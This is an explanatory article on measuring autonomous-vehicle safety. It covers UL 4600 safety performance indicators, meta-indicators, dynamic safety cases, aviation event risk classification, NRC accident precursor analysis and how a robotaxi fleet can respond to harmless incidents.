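Many people in the industry would say that counting harmless events misses the point of safety, which is to reduce injuries and deaths. They would argue that a city is better off with a fleet that halves deaths per kilometre, even if it occasionally blocks a road. On this view, a company wastes its engineers' time by having them work on harmless oddities, and a regulator who delays deployment because of such events causes avoidable deaths. A German government ethics commission gave the idea an official form in 2017, when it said that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Engineers call this a *positive risk balance*. Koopman and Widen mention a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the view that even a 10% improvement should be enough to deploy.

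Part of the reply is that, by the arithmetic above, a new fleet cannot show a lower death rate for years, so anyone who accepts no other evidence has to deploy on trust in the meantime. Injuries and property damage are more common and provide evidence sooner, but Koopman and Widen question how accurately anyone can predict deaths from them, particularly if one bad software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes.

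Koopman also argues that a result can be intolerable even when total deaths fall. He imagines a country in which all cars drive themselves and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that people would not accept the result despite the 30,000 lives saved. The pattern of deaths points to a third option besides these cars and human drivers, which is to fix how the cars behave at red lights near schools. A strict defender of net outcomes who said that people ought to accept the result would be overlooking this option. Engineers might have found the fault earlier from cases in which cars ran red lights and hit nobody.

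Some supporters of the industry would go further and count only the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault. They argue that a company shouldn't have to answer for a human driver who ran into its car, and they point out that if every car were a faultless robotaxi, there might be very few crashes. Insurance claims already sort crashes by blame, so the data exist.

Koopman objects that a car can be dangerous without ever being to blame. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly may get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver, and its passengers' injuries are just as serious when the law blames the car behind. Blame is also usually shared. In one crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding oncoming car, and someone in each vehicle was injured. The company put most of the fault on the other driver, but the turn was still a bad decision. Companies also often make the first judgement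 of blame themselves, from data that nobody else can see. After two of its robotaxis hit the same vehicle behind a tow truck on the same trip, one operator blamed the vehicle for being "improperly" positioned, but later issued a recall to fix the problem.

Koopman helped write UL 4600 and is hardly neutral, but he concedes much to the net-outcome view. He would keep at-fault crashes as a second measure if an independent party assigned blame, because comparing them with all crashes would show whether robotaxis were making roads safer or only shifting blame to human drivers. He regards doing no worse than human drivers as a minimum requirement. If he could have only one measure, he would choose deaths per mile, regardless of fault.

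The case for relying on crash outcomes also gets stronger as a fleet drives further. A developer with a billion kilometres on largely unchanged software could reasonably give a good injury record more weight than a worrying number of harmless incidents. But a developer that replaced its driving software last month has very few kilometres on the new version, so incidents are most of its evidence about how that version behaves on the road.

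## Deciding in advance what will count as unexpected

The taxi's trip down the closed street would have looked uneventful in its logs, because the car did not brake hard or touch anything and its software registered no problem. The developer would find out only if someone had decided beforehand that entering a closed road counts as unexpected, and had arranged to collect data that would show it. Under UL 4600, engineers do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measured values with thresholds, tied to claims in the safety case.

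### From a claim to a violation

A safety case might claim that an autonomous car enters closed roads at most once per 100,000 km. The metric is the number of entries, which the car's software can't count because it would have kept the car off any road it recognised as closed. The developer could instead compare each car's recorded route with the city's list of closures every night, and repeat the comparison a week later to catch closures that the city listed late. The engineers might set the threshold at three entries within 50,000 km, which would be very unlikely if the claim were true. If the fleet reaches that threshold, they treat the claim as false and investigate before deciding whether to revise the safety case or change the system.

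UL 4600 originally defined safety performance indicators (SPIs) as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, thought this definition so general that people would apply the term to measures of comfort. Their definition, which Ratiu and colleagues quote from the 2023 text of the standard, describes an SPI as a metric supported by evidence "that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in ...".

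In that wording, "evidence" means that the value is measured, so a failure rate calculated from a design model doesn't qualify. The threshold is there because it's hard to judge safety from a number alone. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough in a car whose other sensors catch them, but dangerous in a car without those sensors. To "condition" a claim means that the claim is supported while the comparison with the threshold holds and falsified when it fails. A metric without a threshold or a claim, such as smoothness in corners, is only a *key performance indicator* (KPI), though it may still be useful to the product team.

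An SPI that crosses its threshold shows that the claim is false, but Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. For example, the nightly comparison would miss every road that a crew closed without telling the city.

An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, the on-board function that may stop the car when something goes wrong. Koopman and Kane note that a single vehicle has no action to take in response to some SPI violations, and that engineers may find others only later, in fleet-wide records.

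Choosing the threshold takes some statistics. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third element to the metric and the threshold, the *exposure*, which is the distance, time or number of operations over which the count runs. In its example, an aircraft taxis itself along a runway using a neural network to estimate its position, and a backup function should switch the network off when it goes wrong. In 32 invented flight tests the backup failed 8 times, for an estimated success rate of 75% with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. Denney and Pai add one standard deviation to be conservative and arrive at a limit of 2 failures in 10 operations.

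That limit is strict. A backup that performed exactly as it had in the tests would exceed 2 failures in 10 operations about 47% of the time, and the team would then investigate a backup that is no worse than before. A team might accept this for a function that guards against a runway excursion, but it should work out the figure before deployment.

### What developers measure

UL 4600 has a chapter on SPIs. It requires developers to include SPIs in the safety case, and covers how they define the indicators, collect violations and improve the item in response. The standard distinguishes *lagging indicators*, which count incidents and losses that have already happened, from *leading indicators*, which warn before losses occur. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a note in the chapter rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. Elsewhere the standard highly recommends that developers compare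 the leading indicators' predictions with the lagging indicators' later results, and recalibrate. Without this step, a team could keep measuring something unrelated to crashes.

Perception supplies many of the leading indicators. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (Koopman, 2020) includes examples such as how often the software classifies an object with poor confidence and how often an object flickers between two classes. Missed objects are harder to count because nobody has a list of what the car failed to see. Koopman suggests using redundancy. If a car takes a majority vote among three kinds of sensor, engineers can record how often one is outvoted and on what sort of object. This works as long as the sensors fail separately. If all three miss the same strip of yellow tape, there is no disagreement to record.

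*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty from a German research project with four prototype vehicles. The project's safety engineers might want the probability that a car misses a pedestrian at a crossing, but no one can measure that directly while the car is driving. The specialists who build the perception function might offer substitutes, such as the spread of answers among several neural networks, or the weather, time of day and speed, which all affect how well perception works. The teams also had to agree on the indicators early, because each one needs an interface through which the car's software can supply it. If a developer thinks of a good indicator after launch, the vehicles may not record the data for it.

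For driving behaviour, *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) lists how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how long it spends too close to the vehicle ahead. It also includes defect rates in maintenance and inspection. For example, the number of maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs could support a claim that technicians recalibrate sensors correctly after replacing a bumper. Other metrics cover process quality, such as significant defects per thousand lines of code or the share of defects that peer review catches. These process metrics are only indirectly related to crashes, and they count as SPIs only if the safety case relies on, say, peer review to keep certain faults out of the software.

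Some indicators reveal problems that a working safeguard hides. Koopman describes a car with two redundant computers, one of which fails every ten minutes although the safety calculations assume one failure a year. A passenger could ride all day without noticing, because the other computer always takes over. If the second computer were just as unreliable, failures were random and a restart took two seconds, both computers would be down together about once every 25 hours. At one failure a year each, that would happen about once in 8 million years. A developer who recorded only vehicle-level failures would not discover the problem until the car lost both computers at once.

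### Sources outside the planned metrics

By counting fail-safe activations, a developer can see how often the car needed its last line of defence. Koopman recommends measuring both how often the fail-safe activates and how often it works. If the safety case assumes a 99% success rate and the true rate is 90%, ten times as many activations will fail as expected. If the car also needs the fail-safe twice as often as planned, there will be twenty times as many failures.

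A call to a remote assistant records a situation in which the car's software could not decide what to do. The raw count means little, because cars call for many reasons. Koopman makes this point about disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Some come from ordinary bugs, where the engineers knew what the car should do but built it wrongly. Others, which he calls *surprises*, come from a gap in the requirements or in the description of the ODD, and someone has to read the cases to tell the two kinds apart. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, likewise treats human intervention as evidence of the limits of a system's competence. But remote calls can't reveal confident mistakes, like that of the taxi in the closed street, because the software doesn't call when it detects no problem.

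Developers depend on other people to report some safety-relevant events that the vehicle may not capture. *PPR2020 In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, proposes a monitoring scheme that relies mainly on in-vehicle data, but warns against overlooking police reports, public reports and incident investigations because they cover some of these events. The San Francisco fire department's 74 reports fit this description, since in many of those cases the car's log would have shown a stop carried out as designed.

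Even so, the number of complaints is a poor metric because it depends on how many people know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. A falling count may only mean that residents have given up. It makes more sense to check whether the safety case covers what each complaint describes. UL 4600 allows for this in a clause on using data from outside the SPIs to validate and improve them.

### Events within a budget and events nobody considered

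When an event comes in from any source, the engineers first need to know whether the safety case allows for it. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million km. One such incident might be the budgeted one or the start of a trend.

Suppose the fleet has driven 20 million km. At exactly the budgeted rate, the expected number of incidents is 20/100 = 0.2. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of k incidents is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!, where μ is the expected number. With μ = 0.2, the probability of no incidents is 0.819 and that of exactly one is 0.164, so the chance of at least one is about 18% and the chance of at least two is about 1.8%.

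| Incidents in 20 million km | Chance if the fleet is on budget | Chance if the true rate is ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | 86% |
| At least 2 | 1.8% | 59% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 32% |

Over this distance, a fleet that is on budget could plausibly have one incident but is unlikely to have two. However, a team that waits for the second incident has a 41% chance of missing a rate ten times the budgeted one. A sensible compromise is to investigate the first incident and declare the claim false at the second. The threshold must also rise with the distance driven. By 100 million km, a fleet that is exactly on budget has a 26% chance of at least two incidents, so a rule that rejects the claim after two incidents over any distance would eventually reject it for almost any fleet.

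This arithmetic does not apply to a kind of event that nobody considered. When a robotaxi first drove off trailing emergency tape, its developer may not have had an expected number of such events to compare with the one that occurred. If so, the safety case omitted the hazard from its risk estimate, and one event was enough to contradict its claim, explicit or implicit, that the hazard analysis had found everything that mattered.

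A single event is weak evidence of frequency, though. One event in 20 million km is compatible with a true rate as low as one in 390 million km or as high as one in 4 million km, taking the 95% limit on each side. The engineers know at once that the argument has a gap, but they have to investigate to find out how large it is.

A careful developer expects some gaps, especially if rare hazards form a heavy tail, and can set an overall budget for surprises. Koopman borrows the method from software testing, where teams have long estimated how many bugs remain from the number they find each week. If surprises arrive every hour in testing, they will probably arrive about as often after launch. A rising rate may mean that the software has got worse or that the world has changed, in which case the ODD needs revising. The number of surprises never reaches zero, so a new one can fall within the budget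 and still be a gap that somebody has to investigate.

The distinction depends on how finely the team sorts events. A detailed enough description makes any event the first of its kind, while a loose enough one fits any event into an existing category, so the tape becomes one more "misclassified object" within a budget of thousands. An engineer with a deadline will be drawn to the loose description. To guard against this, the team can write down before deployment what each budget covers and why those events are acceptable. If the team accepted misclassified objects because they are mostly litter the car can safely drive over, that reasoning plainly doesn't cover tape around a fire scene.

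### Whether the set of indicators is good enough

Developers who rely on SPIs also argue that the indicators would reveal a failing safety case in time. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, lay out this argument as a tree, like a safety case. Its top goal is that the developer has made the SPIs part of its safety management and uses them to keep the safety case valid for the life of the product. The three supporting goals are that the developer defines the SPIs systematically, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately.

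The first goal requires enough lagging SPIs to capture every incident, loss and near miss at the level of the whole item, and enough leading SPIs to predict losses while there is still time to act. The SPIs must also cover all the important parts of the safety case, and engineers must keep them up to date as the system and its surroundings change. The second goal requires the developer to have a dependable way to record and transmit violations, to analyse the root cause of each one, and to look for trends across indicators.

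Ratiu and colleagues then test their own argument against eleven *challenge claims*, which would undermine it if true. The broadest is that no set of SPIs can be sufficient in an open and changing world. Another is that a safety case is too large for engineers to attach an SPI to every claim, which leaves gaps. Others are that a leading indicator may give too little warning and that the analysis may not find the cause precisely enough to act on.

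These objections are hard to answer in advance, so Ratiu and colleagues propose eight *meta-SPIs*, indicators of how well the other indicators are working.

| What the developer observes | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs and no lower-level SPI had been violated | The set of SPIs gave no early warning |
| A high-level SPI is violated and no lower-level one had been | The lower levels need more SPIs |
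| The same SPI is violated again before analysis of the last violation is finished | The safety team is saturated |
| Analysis of a violation finds no conclusive cause | Diagnostics are too weak |
| Low-level violations continue and other data offer no explanation | The search for trends is failing |
| The same SPI is violated again after a response | The response did not work |
| High-level violations still come as a surprise after the SPIs were updated | The new SPIs predict no better |
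| Violations continue after the developer restricts operation | The restrictions are too loose |

The first, second and seventh rows catch surprises. The first works only after a loss, which leading indicators are meant to prevent. The second is more useful because a high-level claim can fail without anyone being hurt. If the claim "the item obstructs no emergency response" fails while every indicator beneath it looks normal, the team knows it is measuring the wrong things.

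Ratiu and colleagues call this initial work and had not yet tried the meta-SPIs on a fleet. The meta-SPIs also need their own thresholds. One loss without warning may be bad luck in a fleet that faces a heavy tail of rare hazards, and Ratiu and colleagues do not specify how many such losses would show that the set of indicators is inadequate.

### Safety cases that change while the vehicles drive

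In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the *dynamic safety case*, which engineers keep revising with operational data. Much of the recent research is about how much of this revision can be automated. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework that links mathematical proofs from the design stage to monitoring on the road and to updates to the safety argument, because earlier work had mostly handled these stages separately.

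A plain SPI gives a yes or a no. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises runtime monitors for this because they typically report only whether a constraint was violated, and attach no confidence to the probability of failure. They also tend to ignore context, which may itself be uncertain, as when a car's windscreen is wet but it may not be raining.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim values for *belief*, *disbelief* and *uncertainty*, which always add up to 1, instead of a yes or no. If r observations support the claim, s count against it and W is a constant, usually 2, then belief is r/(r+s+W), disbelief is s/(r+s+W) and uncertainty is W/(r+s+W). Uncertainty therefore falls as observations of either kind are added.

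They tried this on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design-time tests the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. In a driving simulator, the monitor checked successive windows of ten camera frames and counted a violation for each frame in which the detector missed at least half the cones within range.

If the new counts were simply added to the 2,440 earlier observations, a window in which all ten frames were violations would lower belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.952. Herd and Heinemann therefore use an asymmetric rule, in which clean windows raise belief gradually and violations immediately shift some of it into disbelief. In one simulated scene, where cones probably hid one another from the camera, belief dropped and then recovered slowly. After a short night drive, much of the uncertainty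 remained because there were too few frames.

The approach suits safety work, where a missed warning is worse than a false one, but it was demonstrated in a simulator that supplied the position of every cone, information a car in traffic would not have. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success. That may do little harm in a simulated construction site, but a day of driving on an empty motorway would raise the belief assigned to the car's ability to detect cones. A frame in which the detector misses four cones out of ten also counts as a success. The method assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when the same half-hidden cone stays in view for several seconds.

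There is no agreed rule yet for how much a given piece of field evidence should strengthen or weaken a claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls such rules essential for certifying systems that change after deployment. Until they exist, automatic updates to claims are best used to direct engineers' attention, and a person should decide whether a claim still holds.

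### Alert floods, vague criteria, quiet thresholds and fear

A developer with 500 indicators, each with a 1.8% chance of a false alarm at every monthly review, will investigate about nine false alarms a month in addition to any real ones. Staff who investigate false alarms for long enough stop believing the real ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the overload of evidence from live operation among the main obstacles to dynamic safety cases, along with a lack of common standards and automation.

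Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations. This delays the response, and during a week's wait, a hundred cars that each drive 200 km a day cover 140,000 km. The delay seems acceptable for budgeted events, where one more observation helps, but it would be a mistake for events of an unconsidered kind, which should go to a person the same day. If the backlog grows anyway, the third meta-SPI in the table gives the developer a definite signal, and Ratiu and colleagues would then take immediate contingency measures.

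False alarms do more harm when the monitor can stop the car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore judges a perception monitor by how much safety it adds and how much availability it takes away, and holds that the monitor should ideally intervene only when necessary. The blocked fire engines in San Francisco suggest that an unnecessary stop can reduce safety as well as availability.

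Another objection is that nobody can call a learned system's behaviour unexpected, because nobody can say what it should have done. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, accept the premise. Driving software may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, and both can be safe, but the average of the two paths leads straight into the obstacle. They conclude that testers need an algorithm to judge whether a response was acceptable, and that this algorithm is itself safety-critical.

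An SPI can set limits on the outcome and leave the choice of path to the software. For example, "keeps at least one metre from pedestrians" can be checked whichever side the car takes. But a randomised path planner may happen to steer the car away from a pedestrian it never detected, and the distance indicator would count that as a success. The team needs a second indicator, on detection, to catch such cases. For behaviour that is hard to specify even this way, such as edging into a junction too assertively, the developer may have to rely on complaints and human reviewers.

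Thresholds also let developers avoid bad news. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so each developer chooses its own numbers and can choose ones that its fleet will never cross, though not necessarily out of dishonesty. Denney and Pai describe *practical drift*, in which operators relax one safeguard after another to improve service, and the lack of accidents makes each change seem harmless.

In the taxiing example, operators let the aircraft stray further before the backup intervenes, so that planes can clear the runway sooner. The backup then fails in 4 out of 10 operations by the original standard. The estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises by about half but stays in the same risk category, so the change looks acceptable. When operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability reaches about 15 times the approved baseline, and they may have no warning of this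 because no aircraft has yet run off the runway.

Denney and Pai's safeguard is to keep the metric unchanged when operations change. The 4 failures appear only because the team kept counting against the original requirement. If the team had redefined "failure" to match the new practice, the indicator might not have shown a problem. A developer should likewise record the reason for each threshold before deployment and have someone outside the operations team approve any change. An assessor might also ask about indicators that have never been violated. Some will belong to true claims, but if high-level claims above them have failed, the thresholds are probably too loose.

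The last difficulty is that staff may be afraid to report what they see. A remote assistant who helped a car out of a bad position may worry that reporting it will look like admitting an error, and a technician who fitted a sensor crookedly has more reason to worry. Koopman says that developers find surprises only if they look for them, and that whether staff pay attention to odd events or dismiss them because they did no harm depends on safety culture. UL 4600 also highly recommends metrics for safety culture, but the most obvious one, the number of staff reports, is ambiguous because it can fall either when cars become safer or when staff become afraid to report.

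When incident reports fall, comparing them with vehicle logs helps to show whether the vehicles have improved or staff are reporting less. Suppose the vehicles log 40 fail-safe stops in a month and remote assistants file reports on 30 of them. If the next month brings 40 stops and 10 reports, the vehicles have not improved and staff are reporting fewer of the stops. This comparison works only for events that the vehicles also record, so it cannot show how many misaligned sensors went unreported. For those, a developer could have a second technician inspect a random sample of repairs and compare the faults found with those staff had reported. A manager whose bonus depends on a low incident count should not choose the sample.

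## Judging how serious a harmless incident was

A developer that records harmless incidents properly will soon have more than its engineers can investigate at once, and it can't rank them by damage because they caused none. Aviation and nuclear power faced this problem long before robotaxis existed, and analysts in both industries rank a harmless event by the accident it might have become. Aviation analysts use a short scoring exercise, while the US nuclear regulator calculates a probability from a model of the plant.

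### Scoring the barriers that remained

An aviation working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) designed event risk classification (ERC) around 2008. According to ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), the analyst asks what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. A conventional risk matrix instead uses the event's likelihood, which is awkward to estimate for something that has already happened.

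The two answers locate the event in a four-by-four table. All four cells in the bottom row, for benign events, have the value 1, so the table has 13 different values. These run up to 2,500 and fall into green, yellow and red bands. Because the values rise exponentially, one serious event outweighs a great many trivial ones when an airline adds up its scores for the year.

In 2020, the European Union made a more detailed version of ERC, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), into law. ERCS follows the core principles of ERC and, as ICAO (2021) stresses, scores the risk of an occurrence rather than its actual outcome. One difference is that analysts using ERCS consider the *worst likely* accident, which may be worse than the most credible one.

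*The common European risk classification scheme*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), contains the full rules. The analyst picks the most likely type of accident, such as a runway collision or a fire, from a list of ten and estimates how many people could have died, which gives a letter for severity. A number from 0 to 9 shows how much protection was left, with 0 meaning that the accident happened.

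| Letter | Possible deaths | Red (high risk) | Yellow (elevated) | Green (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–9 |
| S | 20 to 100 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–9 |
| M | 2 to 19 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–9 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1–2 | 3–9 |
| E | None, but injuries | – | 0–1 | 2–9 |

A further letter, A, is for events that could not have led to an accident.

The number comes from eight weighted barriers, listed in the order they would normally act: the design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure (weight 5), planning (2), regulations and procedures (3), human awareness and action (2), warning systems (3), late recovery (1), protections (1), and low energy (1), which applies only to low-energy accidents such as ground damage. "Protections" explicitly includes providence, so the scheme gives luck a small weight.

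The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event from becoming an accident, then adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that remained or that the analyst assumes remained. Earlier barriers don't count. The analyst then halves the total and rounds up to get the number. If a crew notices a problem in time and every later barrier except low energy is intact, the total is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the number is 4. If only luck prevented the accident, the total and the number are both 1.

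### Two analysts and one closed street

ICAO points out that ERC was designed only for aviation, and that any organisation needs a model of its own barriers before using it. Suppose a robotaxi developer adapts the European version and asks two engineers to score the taxi that drove through the empty work site. Both agree that the design, planning and procedural barriers failed, since the car missed the sign and the map service reported the closure late, but they disagree about almost everything after that.

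| Barrier and weight | Robotaxi equivalent | Perception engineer | Safety engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness and action (2) | Driving software sees people and slows down | Stopped the event | Assumed failed |
| Warning systems (3) | A separate collision-avoidance system brakes | Assumed to remain | Assumed failed |
| Late recovery (1) | A last-moment swerve | Assumed to remain | Assumed failed |
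| Protections (1) | Nobody was in the road | Remained | Stopped the event |
| Total weight | | 7 | 1 |
| Barrier number | | 4 | 1 |

The perception engineer pictures the car hitting one worker and scores the event I4, which is in the green band. The safety engineer pictures a crew working close together and scores it M1, which is red. Each ERCS score also has a numerical value, from 1 for an I4 to 10,000 for an M1 in this case, so that analysts can add events up.

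Most of that gap comes from the barriers. If the safety engineer agreed that only one worker was at risk, the score would be I1, worth 1,000. The number of workers therefore accounts for a factor of 10 and the barriers for a factor of 1,000.

The safety engineer's reading of the rules is better, because the car's ability to detect people can't have prevented an accident on a street with no people. But that reading gives the same score to a taxi that brakes reliably for workers and one that never does. The developer needs to know which kind it has, and can start by checking how the same software behaved near workers on other trips.

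ICAO accepts that expert judgement of barriers is still somewhat subjective, but considers it far less so than in an ordinary risk matrix. It also lists ERC's linear model of accidents, in which barriers fail one after another, as a limitation, and this is a serious one for a robotaxi. If the driving software and the collision-avoidance system use the same camera, low sun could disable both, and the perception engineer's 2 + 3 would count one barrier twice. Nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and the working group no longer meets.

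Scoring can still be useful to a developer if two people score each event separately. A wide difference between their scores usually indicates that nobody has tested one of the barriers under the conditions of that event.

### Simulating what might have happened

Engineers can test such a barrier by *counterfactual simulation*. They reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings, change something, and run the driving software again. For the closed street, they might have a worker step out from behind a parked digger, repeat this with many positions, walking speeds and timings, and count how often the car hits the worker. If workers would be in the car's path on one drive in five, and the car fails to stop for one worker in ten, one such drive in 50 would injure someone.

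How serious engineers judge a harmless incident to be depends heavily on what they assume about other people. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h brakes to a halt at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, with a car 20 m behind it at the same speed. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of t seconds, both cars have the same braking distance, so the driver needs a gap of 13.9t metres. The cars collide if t is more than 1.44 seconds.

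| Assumed reaction time of the driver behind | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 second | Stops 6 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits the robotaxi at 11 km/h |
| 2.0 seconds | Hits the robotaxi at 35 km/h |

An analyst who assumes that every driver reacts within a second will conclude that the event was harmless. If the driver took a second longer, the cars would crash and people in both could be injured. A range of reaction times that includes drivers looking at their phones is more informative than the actual driver's reaction time alone, because the next driver may be less alert.

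The result also depends on how the other road users move in the simulation. If they repeat their recorded movements exactly, a simulated driver may hit a robotaxi that stops earlier than it did on the day, even though a real driver would have braked. If they respond to the robotaxi, somebody has to program how, and courteous simulated drivers will avoid collisions that the robotaxi's mistakes would otherwise cause. Running both versions gives some idea of how much the result depends on this choice. A developer should also settle these assumptions before it simulates a particular event, because it will otherwise be tempted to keep adjusting them until the collision disappears.

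### Calculating the probability of a meltdown

Nuclear analysts work with a more complete model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs an Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which takes events that left a reactor core unharmed and estimates how close they came to damaging it. The NRC set up the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core. A review committee had recommended this kind of analysis in 1978.

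The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If something disturbed the plant, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was broken or out of service but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. For example, suppose a broken pump raises the rate of core damage from 1 to 5 in 100,000 per year and stays broken for three months. The increase in probability is 4 in 100,000 × 0.25, or 1 in 100,000. When both calculations apply, the NRC uses the larger result.

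Contractors first screen the reports that plants must file. An analyst then studies the remaining events and, where necessary, changes the computer model of the plant so that the observed failures have already happened. Equipment that worked during the event keeps its usual chance of failing, because a pump that started might not have. The first estimate leaves out any recovery by the crew. The analyst then considers what the crew could have repaired or done by other means, and a second analyst checks the work. Plant operators get 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

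| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | NRC classification |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Green, not a precursor |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | White, a precursor |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow, a precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Red, an *important* precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Red, a *significant* precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The threshold for counting a disturbance as a precursor depends on the plant and can be higher than one in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes a transformer fire that shut down the Waterford reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The fire was not a precursor because the probability of core damage was 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas was a precursor, even though the probability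 of core damage was only 4 in a million.

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor was an event that no plant had reported. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them carried about 65% of the total risk. On average, those two were each about 67 times as serious as the others. A chart of precursors per year would show almost nothing of this difference, and a chart of a robotaxi fleet's harmless incidents could be just as uninformative.

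Developers can also use conditional probability, but they have no models comparable to the NRC's. A power plant has a fixed layout and a limited number of safety systems, yet most of the NRC's models leave out internal fires or floods, which analysts have to judge separately. Streets are harder to model because they change every day. For a robotaxi, the calculation is most credible for a narrow kind of event with few ways to go wrong, such as entering a work site, and the developer should state the result as a range.

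### When harmless events coincide

In 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel lid. A screen that supplied water for emergency cooling might have clogged, and the pumps that would have circulated the water might have failed. Staff discovered these problems on different dates, but a leak would have been much more dangerous if the emergency cooling did not work. Considering the problems together, the NRC put the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, although the core was not harmed.

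The NRC calls overlapping failures *windowed* events. Its usual process for rating inspection findings assesses each of the operator's failings separately and generally does not combine failures with separate causes. The precursor programme does, which is one reason the NRC runs both.

A car with two safeguards can show the same effect. Suppose the main software and an independent braking system each fail to respond to one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is one in a million per encounter. If a software update makes the main system fail one time in ten, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. It rises by the same amount if a misaligned sensor makes only the braking system fail that often. With both faults present, the risk is 1 in 100, and the increase is about 50 times the sum of the two separate increases. An engineer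 who assessed each fault separately could correctly close both as minor and still leave a dangerous car on the road.

Events in different cars can also combine, because the cars share streets and support staff. Suppose a developer has ten remote assistants, each of whom needs three minutes to free a stopped car. If 100 cars stop at different times, they block the road for 300 minutes in total. If they all stop at once, the last ones wait half an hour and the total is 1,650 minutes. A fire engine that could get past one stopped car may also find every route blocked. Cars might all stop at once when traffic signals lose power across a city, as many signals did in San Francisco in December 2025.

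Adding up severity scores misses both effects, because a sum treats each event as if it had happened alone. When engineers log a new incident, they should check which other faults are still open and whether any of them weakens a safeguard against the new one. The NRC's analysts look for overlaps in up to a year of a plant's past reports, though plants don't usually have to report the failure of a single backup. A developer can search more thoroughly because it has all its own maintenance records.

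### What the fleet does in the meantime

Finding the root cause can take weeks, and the fleet may be driving with the same fault meanwhile. The NRC has a separate, quicker assessment, which its staff normally complete within several days of an event, to help decide how closely to inspect the plant. A robotaxi developer has to decide at least as fast whether to continue, restrict or stop the service. Legal reporting deadlines may also fall within those few days.

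Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of restrictions that depend on how much the risk has risen. At the mild end, the developer adds to its safety margins, for instance by lowering the cars' speed. It can also exclude certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. The time available to act depends on the increase in risk and the size of the fleet.

A hypothetical example shows how much fleet size matters. A developer has 2,500 vehicles, each driving 300 km a day, and one kind of harmless event happens once per 2 million km. A repair will take 30 days. In that time the fleet will drive 2,500 × 300 × 30 = 22.5 million km and have about 11 more events. If one event in 50 would injure someone, the expected number of events with an injury is 11.25/50 = 0.225, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20%. With 100 vehicles, the chance would be about 0.9%.

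| Response during the 30 days (hypothetical) | Expected events | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 11.25 | 20% |
| Drive more slowly, so that one event in 100 injures someone | 11.25 | 11% |
| Avoid the areas where 80% of events occur | 2.25 | 4% |
| Avoid the same areas, but only after three days | 3.15 | 6% |
| Ground the fleet | 0 | 0% |

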